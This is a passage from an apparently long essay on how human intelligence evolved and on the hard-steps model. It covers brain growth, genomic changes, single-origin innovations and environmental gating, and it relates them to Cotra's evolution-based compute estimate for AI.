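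Natural selection could have enlarged the human brain far faster than it did. Gingerich's typical rate of change was 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists measure in living populations. If the brain tripled in 3 million years, and brain size within a species had a standard deviation of about 10%, the total change was about 11 standard deviations. At 0.15 per generation, always in the same direction, that would have taken about 75 generations, but it took roughly 120,000. Most of the steps must have cancelled out, so brain growth was probably limited by how often a larger brain was a net advantage, or how often a useful mutation arose, rather than by the speed of selection.

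#### Growth within species

Average brain size can rise because brains grow within each species or because new species start with larger brains than the old ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to estimate the trends within and between species separately. They split each skull's date into the average date of its species and the difference from that average, and did the same for body weight. Many dates, weights and species labels are uncertain, so they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values and family trees.

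They found that brains grew over time within species. After accounting for body weight, they found no further trend between species, and the number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size. Species with heavier bodies had larger brains, which kept the gains of earlier species from disappearing. Brains also grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

Püschel and colleagues had no estimate of body weight for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they usually drew a weight at random from the range known for the species. This could hide a link between brain size and body weight within species, although that link is also weak in living people and other primates. Filling in the weights by another method gave the same results.

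*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues instead that the record does not look like smooth growth within species. It finds many long periods without growth, both in single regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia. Gingerich's finding of little change over 800,000 years supports this view, though he treated the skulls as one broad lineage. The disagreement partly reflects how researchers sort skulls into species, which remains uncertain.

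If Püschel and colleagues are right, Neanderthals and our own ancestors evolved larger brains independently after their lineages split. In that case, the last few hundred millilitres of brain volume probably did not require a rare accident. But as with the many origins of eyes, both lineages could have inherited from their common ancestor an unlikely change that made this growth possible.

### How exceptional the growth was

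Whether the human brain is unusually large for a primate depends on the method. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found it only 10% heavier than expected for our body weight. They object that the study ignored shared ancestry and included humans in the data used to calculate the expected weight, which pulls that figure towards the human value. When they left out all hominins, the predicted volume for humans was 438 ml, less than a third of the actual volume. But without adjusting for body weight, humans did not stand out statistically, because primate brains vary almost a thousandfold in size.

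Another earlier study found that the human brain grew by an exceptional amount but not at an exceptional rate relative to the body. Miller and colleagues asked instead whether the excess of brain size over the prediction had grown at an increasing rate. A model with steady growth fitted the hominins clearly worse than models in which evolution sped up towards the present. This result rests on only nine species, but Püschel and colleagues also found acceleration in data from individual skulls. Both papers suggest a feedback in which larger brains made culture or language more useful, which in turn favoured larger brains.

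The brain's proportions changed less than its size. The human neocortex is very large for a primate of our body weight, but not for a primate whose other brain regions are as large as ours. Miller and colleagues found only one general shift in the relative size of the neocortex, in the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, became relatively larger in the ancestors of apes. In outline, the human brain looks like a much larger ape brain, though these measurements would not show any important changes to its wiring.

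### Differences in the genome

Tens of millions of mutations separate people from chimpanzees, but probably only a small fraction contribute much to human traits, according to *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*. That fraction became easier to find when Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published genomes of our closest relatives that include the long repeated stretches, where copied genes often lie, that earlier versions lacked.

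One way to search is to look for human accelerated regions, or HARs, which are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals but changed quickly in our ancestors. They probably do something useful, because other mammals kept them almost unchanged, and the quick change suggests they may do something new in people. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 HARs, averaging 260 letters each. Together they make up about 780,000 letters, or 0.025% of the genome. About 96% lie outside the parts that code for proteins, and many are enhancers, which control how active a gene is.

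A newer list contains 1,581 "human ancestor quickly evolved regions", or HAQERs, the parts of the genome that changed most in our lineage. A region can be included without evidence that its DNA was useful before. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* explains that HAQERs can include useful DNA that evolved from sequences with no previous function.

Other candidates are accidental copies of older genes. *ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy, and a later change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new effect. When researchers put it into the embryos of mice and marmosets, it increased the number of cells that go on to produce neurons, and the marmosets developed a larger neocortex. *NOTCH2NL*, also a partial copy, delays these cells from turning into neurons, so they divide more often and eventually produce more neurons. Chimpanzees and gorillas also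 carry copies of *NOTCH2NL*, but theirs don't work. As with the citrate-eating bacteria, an accidental copy gave evolution a starting point close to something useful.

#### Which changes matter for thinking

Nobody knows which of these differences made people more intelligent. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* links one enhancer to cognitive flexibility, but states that little is known about what HARs do and that most of the evidence comes from mice. Mice with the human version of one HAR develop a larger cortex. The human version of another HAR changes a gene in a way that suggests the HAR played a role in the evolution of our limbs. *The trait-specific timing of accelerated genomic change in the human lineage* links fast-changing regions to breathing and metabolism as well as to psychiatric traits and the size of the visual cortex.

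*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examines cognition more directly. It used a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on cognitive performance, and measured how much each part of the genome contributed. HAQERs make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but their part of the score predicted some language abilities, especially how well people repeat sentences.

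This method detects only variants that still differ between living people. A mutation that was essential for human thought and spread to everyone can't explain why one person repeats sentences better than another. Animal experiments can show that a gene enlarges a mouse's cortex, but not what it did for our ancestors. That leaves thousands of candidates in the genome, and we can't yet tell whether human intelligence needed hundreds of small changes or a few rare ones.

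### Did language come from one mutation?

Language is the usual candidate for a sudden change. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that its core is a single operation called Merge, which combines two units into one. Merge can then combine the result with something else, so a speaker can join "read" to "books", then "will" to "read books", and so on without limit. On this view, only humans have Merge, and an animal either has it or lacks it entirely.

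According to *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, which criticises their argument, Berwick and Chomsky also claim that symbolic behaviour exploded after modern humans appeared but before they left Africa, roughly 100,000 years ago. They conclude that there was too little time for many separate changes, so a single genetic change must have produced Merge. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, written with two colleagues, they distinguish language from communication. They think Merge was useful mainly for thought, so the first person to have it would have benefited without anyone to talk to.

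de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested whether the short time really favours a single mutation. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of no more than about 15,000. Then they separated two probabilities: that a mutation with a given advantage arises at all, and that it spreads to everyone once it has arisen.

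Large advantages help a mutation spread. If its carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as other people, the chance that a single new copy spreads to everyone is, by their formula, about

1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s)).

Most new mutations disappear by chance, even very useful ones. The probability that a new mutation survives is 1% if it gives an advantage of 1%, 9% if it gives an advantage of 10%, and 49% if it doubles the number of offspring.

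But large advantages are also much rarer. Suppose, for example, that helpful mutations give an average advantage of 1% and that larger advantages are exponentially less common. About one helpful mutation in 22,000 would then give an advantage of at least 10%, and about one in 10^43 would at least double the number of offspring. The better odds of spreading can't make up for their rarity. De Boer and colleagues concluded that the most likely route is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects. Several can spread at the same time, and if one disappears by chance, another with a similar effect will probably turn up.

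If language helps only when other people have it too, a new mutation for it has almost no advantage while it is rare, and de Boer and colleagues found that its chance of spreading falls sharply. Gradual accounts of language evolution based on communication therefore need an explanation of how the first steps spread, perhaps among close relatives.

The result also assumes that both of the routes it compares were possible. If nothing short of Merge was of any use, there was no gradual route, and the rarity of the mutation would be no reason to doubt that it happened, because people with language would exist only on planets where it had. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* questions whether Merge implies a single step, and points to growing evidence that our species evolved over many stages and in several populations. If so, the window that Berwick and Chomsky rely on was longer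 than they assume.

### Room for one hard step

The hard-steps model limits how much luck the human lineage could have had. With five hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years, the chance that a given gap between them is shorter than x billion years is

1 − (1 − x/5.2)^5.

| Period | Length (million years) | Chance that a given gap is this short |
|---|---|---|
| Since *Homo* appeared | 2.5 | 0.2% |
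| Since the split from chimpanzees | 6 | 0.6% |
| Since the split from elephants | 100 | 9% |
| Since the split from crows | 300 | 26% |
| Since the first neurons | 600 | 46% |

Two hard steps since the split from chimpanzees would have to be less than 6 million years apart. As Shulman and Bostrom concluded, there was therefore probably at most one, unless frequent catastrophes bunched the steps together.

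One hard step is still possible. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step to be plausible. But the wait for a hard step begins when the previous one ends, which may have been long before *Australopithecus* appeared. If the previous hard step was the origin of animals, the wait for the next lasted around 600 million years, and our split from chimpanzees came near the end of it. The split stands out only because chimpanzees survived and our closer relatives did not. And if human-level intelligence follows soon after the last hard step, observers will always find that step in their recent past, however long it took.

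Brain growth is a poor candidate for such a step, because it continued for more than 2 million years and probably happened separately in several species. A rare change could still have started that growth, or altered how the brain works without affecting its size. Merge would be an example of such a change in function if it came from one mutation.

### Two readings of the tempo

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that the human lineage shows strong returns to better thinking. He was trying to predict what would happen if an AI system could improve its own design, including whether each improvement would make the next easier or harder.

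He started from the fact that our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Selection can change organ size quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a person, the change should have taken much less time. He therefore attributed most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning better ways of processing information. But his argument doesn't rule out a long wait before the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its disadvantages.

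Yudkowsky then considered the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. A more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size and used less energy, but brains grew instead. He concluded that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that more intelligence kept improving survival and reproduction.

He also saw no sign that progress had slowed. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, he would expect other species to be catching up with us, and later stages of human evolution to have taken much longer than earlier ones. He acknowledged that selection on the brain had probably become stronger over time, which could explain an acceleration even if improvements were not getting easier to find. The acceleration later found by Miller and colleagues, and by Püschel and colleagues, fits his account of brain growth,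 though neither group measured intelligence.

Yudkowsky expected engineers to follow a similar curve. If they took eighty years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. He also thought it pointless to use the growth of computing power alone to predict when AI will arrive, because better algorithms keep changing how much computation a task needs.

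#### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different explanation in a 2018 essay on how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by Richard Ngo, quotes his argument at length. Christiano argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for making technology, doing science or building on one another's knowledge. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection for those changes. Once selection began to favor these abilities, they improved quickly.

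Christiano argued that AI developers select for usefulness all along, so the usefulness of their systems should rise more smoothly. On this account, the speed of human evolution is better evidence about what evolution was selecting for than about intelligence.

Ngo found the argument plausible but not fully convincing. He gave three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, with a rough probability for each. Advanced culture may not be useful to less capable animals (40%), selection may not reward it directly even though it would be useful (45%), or it may be too complex for them to evolve (15%). Only the second reason fits Christiano's argument well.

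Ngo cited work on how accurately animals copy skills from one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes, on average, with the tenth learner; at 95%, it comes with the twentieth. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture far more valuable, without any change in what evolution selects for. Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid evolution's oversights, since AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years.

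Culture could also explain the sudden change without any sudden improvement in brains. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly, but that the improvement made little difference until culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. It also argues that AI research is unlikely to have a comparable store of unused learning, because each new leading model already uses far more computation than the last.

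#### A small change can be hard to find

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the subject again in writing in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that the path should look different if developers select for general ability directly. But he argued that natural selection works by adding genes and had time to add only a few, while people can do vastly more kinds of things than chimpanzees. He concluded that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to produce very general intelligence, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

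Even if he is right about the size of the change, it could still have been hard to find. A population of 10,000 people would take nearly 3 billion years to find a change of just 20 letters of DNA, or 40 bits, unless some of those letters helped before the rest were in place.

Christiano's argument suggests that Cotra's ceiling is higher than necessary for the stage from a chimpanzee's brain to a person's, since developers can select for the right abilities from the start. But selecting for an ability speeds up a search only if partial progress towards it can be detected. We can't yet tell from fossils or genomes whether our ancestors could have made such detectable partial progress.

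## Why some innovations happened only once

Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times in separate lineages, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that their evolution was not at all improbable. The eukaryotic cell and human language each seem to have evolved only once. Biologists usually take a single origin as a sign that an innovation was unlikely. If so, every such innovation that human evolution required is a candidate for a hard step.

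The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler turned this idea into a test in 1986. To count as a hard step, an innovation had to be essential for intelligence, to have happened only once and to depend on many genes. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains the last condition. A trait can look unique because other lineages had it and lost it, but Barrow and Tipler thought that losing a trait built from many genes would leave traces in the descendants. This reasoning fails if the other lineages left no descendants.

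### The cases side by side

The table compares the transitions described so far and adds oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which evolved in the ancestors of cyanobacteria. Cyanobacteria are not our ancestors, but no oxygen-breathing organism could have evolved without them. The date range for animals runs from about 780 Ma, the molecular clock estimate in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, to 571 Ma, the date of the first possible fossils. Gaps are in billions of years.

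| Transition | Date | Gap since the row above | Known separate origins | Strongest evidence for rarity | Strongest evidence against rarity | Must an AI builder repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 4.2–3.5 Ga | 0.2–0.9 (since the first oceans) | 1 | Even the simplest self-copying molecule looks hard to make by chance | Life may have begun soon after the oceans formed | No |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 3.0–2.4 Ga | 0.5–1.8 | 1 | Only the ancestors of cyanobacteria evolved it | Cyanobacteria may have kept out later attempts | No |
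| Eukaryotic cell | 1.8–1.7 Ga | 0.6–1.3 | 1 | Every known eukaryote descends from one merger | The host may have become complex gradually before the merger | No |
| Animals | 780–570 Ma | 0.9–1.2 | 1 (over 40 for multicellular life in general) | No other complex multicellular group feeds by swallowing cells | Single-celled relatives already had many of the genes | No |
| Neurons | About 600 Ma | Under 0.2 | 1 or 2 | Sponges and placozoans have none | Comb jellies may have evolved them separately | No, unless early neurons had a rare property that brains need |
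| Large brains | Largest in birds and mammals since about 23 Ma | About 0.6 | At least 3 | All the lineages may depend on the same inherited genes | Octopuses, birds and mammals evolved them separately | Yes |
| Human-level intelligence | By 0.3 Ma | About 0.02 | 1 | No other lineage with a very large brain has reached it | Brains grew in many steps, perhaps separately in Neanderthals | Yes |

An engineer can skip most of the transitions with a single known origin. An engineer does have to match large brains, but they evolved several times. Human-level intelligence is the only transition listed here that has a single known origin and that an engineer has to repeat, so it matters most for Cotra's ceiling. The older transitions are still useful because biologists have worked out several explanations for why they happened only once.

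### What a single origin can mean

An innovation may have evolved only once because it was improbable. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* describes some innovations as "Black Swan events", which happened only once because they required many factors. But an easy innovation can also have a single known origin. The first lineage to gain it may have filled the niche and kept other lineages out (a priority effect). Or the innovation may have evolved several times, and all but one of the lineages disappeared without leaving recognisable evidence.

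How much we can learn from a single origin depends on how often easy innovations look unique. If half of them do, while hard ones nearly always do, a single origin only doubles the odds that the innovation was hard. If one easy innovation in twenty looks unique, the odds rise twentyfold. Even a twentyfold increase is small when estimates of how long the hard steps take range over many orders of magnitude.

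#### Lost origins

In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that biologists considered unique and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, and the repeated ones included multicellularity, eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Most of the unique innovations, though not human language, were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. Because evidence disappears with age, Vermeij concluded that many ancient innovations look unique only because traces of their other origins have been lost. He thinks that photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even language would evolve again, at different times and in somewhat different forms, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*.

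He described two ways evidence of an origin can disappear. First, many lineages that evolve an innovation that evolved more than once never have many species, so they die out easily. Of the groups with a fossil record that had evolved such an innovation fairly recently, 50–75% had five or fewer species. Second, if two close relatives evolved the same thing at about the same time, later mutations may have overwritten so many of the genetic differences between them that geneticists can no longer tell the two apart.

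Unique traits could also cluster early because new designs face less competition at first. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that Vermeij and Tracy Thomson found a similar pattern in molluscs. Of 96 unique traits, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years of mollusc history and 50 in the next 444 million, so the rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million. Mollusc shells fossilise well, which makes lost evidence a less convincing explanation here than for ancient microbes. Smaller peaks followed mass extinctions, which fits the idea that established species usually keep new designs out. But the way of counting may explain part of the early cluster, because a trait that defines molluscs, such as the muscular foot they move on, had to appear near their origin.

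#### A second capture

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily evidence of a second origin could vanish. Plants and most algae photosynthesize with chloroplasts, which descend from a cyanobacterium that a eukaryotic cell took in more than 1.03 billion years ago. Biologists long treated this capture as unique, but *Paulinella* has similar compartments from a different line of cyanobacteria, which its ancestors took in only 90 to 140 million years ago. Genes in the amoeba's nucleus encode some of the proteins that these compartments use, a hallmark of a part of the cell rather than a bacterium living inside it.

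Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, while the older capture of a cyanobacterium led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had evolved and died out before the Cambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as a second origin. They suggest that some puzzling fossils between 2.5 and 0.54 billion years old, which researchers usually assign to eukaryotes, could come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea.

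*Paulinella* is good evidence that capturing a photosynthetic bacterium is not extremely rare. If such captures happened once every trillion years on average, the chance of a second within a billion years of the first would be about one in a thousand. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors were already eukaryotes, so they probably had the machinery for swallowing other cells. The host that took in the ancestor of mitochondria may not have had it, so *Paulinella* is much weaker evidence about how rare the origin of eukaryotes was.

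### When the first arrival blocks the rest

*Paulinella* evolved its photosynthetic compartments about 900 million years after the first algae appeared, so existing algae did not completely prevent this. Established organisms may have been more effective at preventing other innovations. Charles Darwin, for example, speculated in a letter that living things would now devour any matter that was becoming alive.

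*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) describes how this kind of blocking could happen with phototrophy, the use of light for energy. Phototrophy evolved twice. Some microbes use a small protein that contains a single molecule of retinal and pushes one proton across a membrane for each photon it absorbs. Plants, cyanobacteria and some other bacteria use chlorophyll in a protein complex at least five times as heavy, which typically moves two to four protons per photon.

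By their calculations, retinal gives more energy per gram of protein in bright light, and chlorophyll gives more in dim light. They put the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, close to the brightness at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. A new system would start out inefficient, so at any brightness it would do worse than one of the existing two.

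Burnetti and colleagues think the retinal system came first. Chlorophyll systems could still get started because they can use light to turn carbon dioxide into living matter, which retinal systems cannot do. The team predicts that any biosphere will have at most two well-developed ways of using light.

This explains why no third system has appeared, but it is weaker evidence about the oxygen-producing version of the chlorophyll system, which our ancestors depended on and which evolved only once. The retinal system is much simpler, so its separate origin does not show that oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolves easily. The Earth scientists Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson speculated that the first cyanobacteria outcompeted other potential oxygen producers before those had perfected the chemistry, but we have no direct evidence that such competitors existed.

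An innovation can also destroy the conditions it came from, which Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call pulling up the ladder. For example, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, and life probably could not begin in an oxygen-rich atmosphere. There are similar proposals for other transitions, but not all biologists accept them. Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle considered it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of living eukaryotes drove all similar cells to extinction.

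Priority effects remove one reason to think that an innovation was improbable, but they do not show that it was easy. The first success would fill the niche and keep out later ones whether it took a million years or a trillion.

### Waiting for the planet to change

Mills and colleagues use priority effects and lost evidence to explain single origins without hard steps. They explain the dates by environmental gating, in which each transition had to wait until the Earth's surface allowed it, and people arrived late because the conditions they need did too.

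Oxygen is their main example. The air held less than 0.001% of today's oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 Ga. Most estimates then put it at 1–10% of today's level or more, though some are lower, and it settled near that level only about 420 to 400 Ma. Mills and colleagues compared this history with the least oxygen that each transition would have needed:

| Transition | Least oxygen needed (share of today's level) | Share of the Earth's history that was ruled out |
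|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001–0.4% | 52% |
| Animals | 0.1–1% (very uncertain) | at least 52% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 53–59% | 91% |
| Industry that burns fuel | about 88% | 91% |

The figure for people comes from the highest permanent settlements, so it reflects what living people can tolerate. An intelligent animal whose ancestors had always lived in thin air might need less oxygen. The figure for animals comes mostly from the physiology of living species, and the one for eukaryotes comes from respiration and steroid synthesis, which need oxygen and which their last common ancestor probably used.

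The first cells and photosynthesis need a different explanation, because both began before the air contained much oxygen. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until impacts large enough to sterilise the planet had ended. Photosynthesis may not have been possible until the sea cooled. Some chemical evidence suggests that early seas were hotter than 70°C, about the limit for cyanobacteria, but many climate models put them between 0 and 40°C. If the models are right, a shortage of land or fresh water may have caused the delay instead.

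#### How well oxygen fits the dates

A lack of oxygen may have held back one step in the evolution of the eukaryotic cell, the host's uptake of a bacterium. Kay and colleagues date that step to soon after oxygen began to build up. By their dates, though, the host had started to become complex long before, so a lack of oxygen did not hold back that earlier part.

It is harder to tell for animals, because by some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Low levels of oxygen may even have kept bodies small. In one experiment, snowflake yeast grew much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to its original size at 27%. Mills and colleagues are unsure whether this applies to animals, because animals' single-celled ancestors probably had flagella, whip-like structures that could have moved fresh water past a colony.

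Oxygen explains the timing of people least well. It has been near today's level for about 400 million years, so it cannot account for the wait since then. If the window for people opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, it lasts 1.4 billion years, and people arrived 29% of the way through. Under Carter's model, people would arrive this early or earlier 29% of the time if there were one hard step in the window, 8% of the time if there were two, and 2% if there were three. If oxygen did delay the start of the window, several hard steps since then are therefore unlikely, but one is still possible. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started their calculation later to allow for oxygen, their results were still consistent with very slow rates.

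Gating also does not explain why a transition happened only once. When a barrier disappears, several lineages that were ready for the transition should make it at about the same time. Mills and colleagues therefore also need priority effects or lost evidence to explain why we see only one. They acknowledge that they have not refuted the hard-steps model, and describe their own as a testable alternative.

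Their alternative also depends on the environment changing predictably. They argue that the first rise in oxygen was only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, though estimates of the delay range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. On a planet with a different size or composition, oxygen might build up faster than it did on Earth, too late for humans to evolve, or not at all. If the rise in oxygen was improbable, Earth's history still includes hard steps, but some of them are geological.

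### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered the paper on his blog in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, where he distinguished four kinds of step:

- In an "enable" step, something has to wait until the conditions allow it.
- In a "delay" step, a process takes a roughly fixed time.
- In a "try-try" step, a random search goes on with the same chance of success every year. Hard steps are of this kind.
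- In a "try-once" step, there is one chance, and a failure is permanent.

Hanson accepted that each known transition might have been an enable or delay step, because we know too little to rule it out. He objected, however, that the gaps between transitions are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts such similar gaps on average, but he thought they would be a remarkable coincidence if every transition had happened only when its own conditions were met.

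The coincidence is less remarkable than it sounds. The gaps between steps are more even than the hard-steps model predicts for a single planet, and observers who arrived at a random time would have as little time left as we do about one time in five. But Mills and colleagues still need to explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, when the time life has before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable is also billions of years. If the delay varies widely between planets, this may be a selection effect, because observers never evolve on planets where oxygen builds up too slowly.

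Hanson's other objection is that the universe looks empty. He estimates that a visibly expanding civilisation arises only about once in a million galaxies. If there are no hard steps, something else must stop nearly all planets from producing one, and he thinks it would have to be a very unlikely try-once step. When the final version of the paper appeared in February 2025, he noted that the paper predicts signs of technology will be common on old enough Earth-like planets. Almost all of the improbability would then have to lie between our present stage and visible expansion, and the paper does not discuss this.

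This argument depends on whether we would see such civilisations if they existed. Mills and colleagues note that most researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence aren't puzzled by their lack of success, because they have searched so little of the sky. Hanson's estimate also covers the whole path from dead matter to expansion across space. The origin of life alone could explain why few planets complete that path, and engineers can skip that step.

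### Two thresholds for codes

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to just two transitions, the genetic code and symbolic language. They note that neither Hanson's list of steps nor the five that Mills and colleagues examined explicitly includes them.

Cellular life and language both required a code and something to interpret it. Cells read DNA with molecular machinery that the DNA itself encodes. If the code is C and the interpreter is I, the code has to specify the interpreter, I = f(C), and the organism that the interpreter helps to build has to preserve the code, C = g(I). A working pair has to satisfy both equations at once, because a change to the code or the interpreter can make the other useless. Prokopenko and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck. In language, the words and grammar are the code, and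 the shared rules listeners use to understand them are the interpreter.

They argue that a population can reach such a pair only if its members coordinate, and they use standard games to show why this is difficult. In one version of the Stag Hunt, hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, and anyone can get 3 by catching a hare. Hunting stags is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the others do it. Similarly, a word is useful only if enough listeners understand it. Cooperation also makes a shared code more valuable, and a shared code makes cooperation easier, so a failure in one can undermine the other.

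They acknowledge that the rest is conjecture. They suggest that populations have to pass through a saddle point, a state that attracts them from some directions and repels them in others. A ball on a mountain pass rolls towards the middle from the slopes on either side, but can then roll down into either valley. If the route through is narrow, most populations end up in a stable state without a genetic code, which may prevent them from ever gaining one. Populations that gained a code may have crossed early, before they settled into another state. The code's early appearance would then not show that it evolved easily.

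A code and its interpreter must fit each other, which is a good reason to expect difficulty, but Prokopenko and colleagues do not estimate how narrow the route is or how often populations get through. Tipping points also occur in easy problems. Drivers who must agree on one side of the road face one, for example, and they settle on a side quickly. A small group can also get past a tipping point by chance. Prokopenko and colleagues accept that gradual change probably prepared the way for both transitions.

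Even if language was improbable for this reason, the difficulty need not apply to AI. Engineers can train a system to learn a language from text that people have already written, so they do not need a population of agents to invent and agree on one.

### Telling the explanations apart

An innovation may have happened only once because it was improbable or because the first lineage to evolve it blocked others. Repeated trials in isolation can distinguish these explanations, because lineages that never meet cannot block each other. Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria lived in separate flasks, so competition between them cannot explain why only one evolved the ability to use citrate.

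Lineages that share an ocean or a continent are not isolated in this way. They also share genes, which makes a second origin easier, and so weaker as evidence. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites a study by Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer ago two lineages separated, the less likely they are to evolve the same adaptation by the same genetic route. A second origin is therefore most informative in a distant relative. *The Cosmic Zoo*, by Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), also judges explanations by how often an innovation has happened, without trying to settle how it evolved.

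To test environmental gating, Mills and colleagues propose to work out the conditions each transition needed, including oxygen, temperature, acidity and saltiness, and compare them with reconstructions of the ancient Earth. Gating would become less plausible if the right conditions had existed for a billion years before a transition. Fossils of several lineages that made the transition at about the same time, soon after the conditions became right, would support it.

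Our species may have stopped others from reaching human-level intelligence, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction, but this leaves much of the wait for that intelligence unexplained. *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, so it could not have held back other large-brained lineages during the millions of years before that. Lost evidence could explain the wait only if an earlier species had reached our level and disappeared. Mills and colleagues, citing a study by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank, consider it arguable that we could not detect an ancient industrial civilisation in the rocks, but this gives us no reason to think that there was one. The long wait is therefore more likely to reflect a slow or improbable last stage, or a lack of selection for the abilities that make people powerful.

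Prokopenko and colleagues propose testing for language by whether a communication system balances the effort of speakers and listeners almost optimally. Human languages seem to do this, while animal communication does not seem to. If this holds up, it would support a real threshold between human language and animal communication. Honeybees, for example, can dance to tell their hive mates where to find food, but they cannot combine dances into more complex messages or say that there is no food. Even a clear threshold would not show that crossing it was improbable. To estimate that probability, researchers would need to simulate many populations and count how many cross it.

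Other planets would provide the isolated trials that Earth cannot. Mills and colleagues predict that Earth-like planets will commonly have atmospheres like Earth's at different stages of its history, with more oxygen on older planets. If life is common but oxygen is rare, oxygen-producing photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is probably a hard step. Finding oxygen on most old planets would count against that, but we still would not know how often animals there evolve human-level intelligence. Signs of technology on many planets would be evidence that this last stage is easy.

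## Correcting the 10^41 estimate for luck and cost

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP estimate covers one successful run of evolution, from the first neurons to humans. Anyone repeating the process might also need computation for failed runs, and would need more to simulate the animals' environment, which her estimate leaves out. On the other hand, much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and AI developers could skip that part.

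Only luck after the first neurons evolved can raise the estimate, since AI developers don't have to repeat the earlier steps. Luck in the origin of neurons would matter only if the first ones happened to have a rare property that large brains need.

### Evolution on many planets

In a LessWrong post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil imagines evolution as a search that runs on many planets and produces general intelligence on only a few. Only those few planets have anyone to ask how hard intelligence was to produce, so the computation used on one of them is too low an estimate of the computation required. Erdil proposes dividing it by the chance that a run succeeds. But we can learn almost nothing about that chance from our own success, and he worried that this could "make the entire estimate worthless".

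One reader asked whether good and bad luck might cancel out, since evolution could also have been unusually slow on Earth. Erdil replied that good luck is more likely because we see no alien civilisations, so something must stop most planets from producing ones we can see. He added that all of this luck could have come at the origin of life, a step AI developers can skip.

The multiplication itself is also open to question. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's collection of the main objections to Cotra's figure, quotes a reply in which John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom) argued that running N separate searches and keeping the best one is far less useful than running one search for N times as long. Erdil agreed, but he didn't think this solved the problem. In an infinite universe there could be any number of failed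 planets for each success, so even a correction that grows very slowly with that number has no upper limit.

### Repeating Earths or extending one

Carter's model shows how much Schulman's point matters. The calculation here, which applies Carter's formula to the compute a search requires, is an illustration, not a published estimate.

Suppose the path from neurons to people contained n hard steps that had to happen in order, each with an average wait of w. Let T be the time that one run covers, about 600 million years. If w is much longer than T, the chance that a run completes every step is about

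(T/w)^n / n!

Someone who keeps starting again from the first neurons, and stops each run after time T, needs as many runs as the reciprocal of that chance. The cost goes up by a factor of

n! × (w/T)^n.

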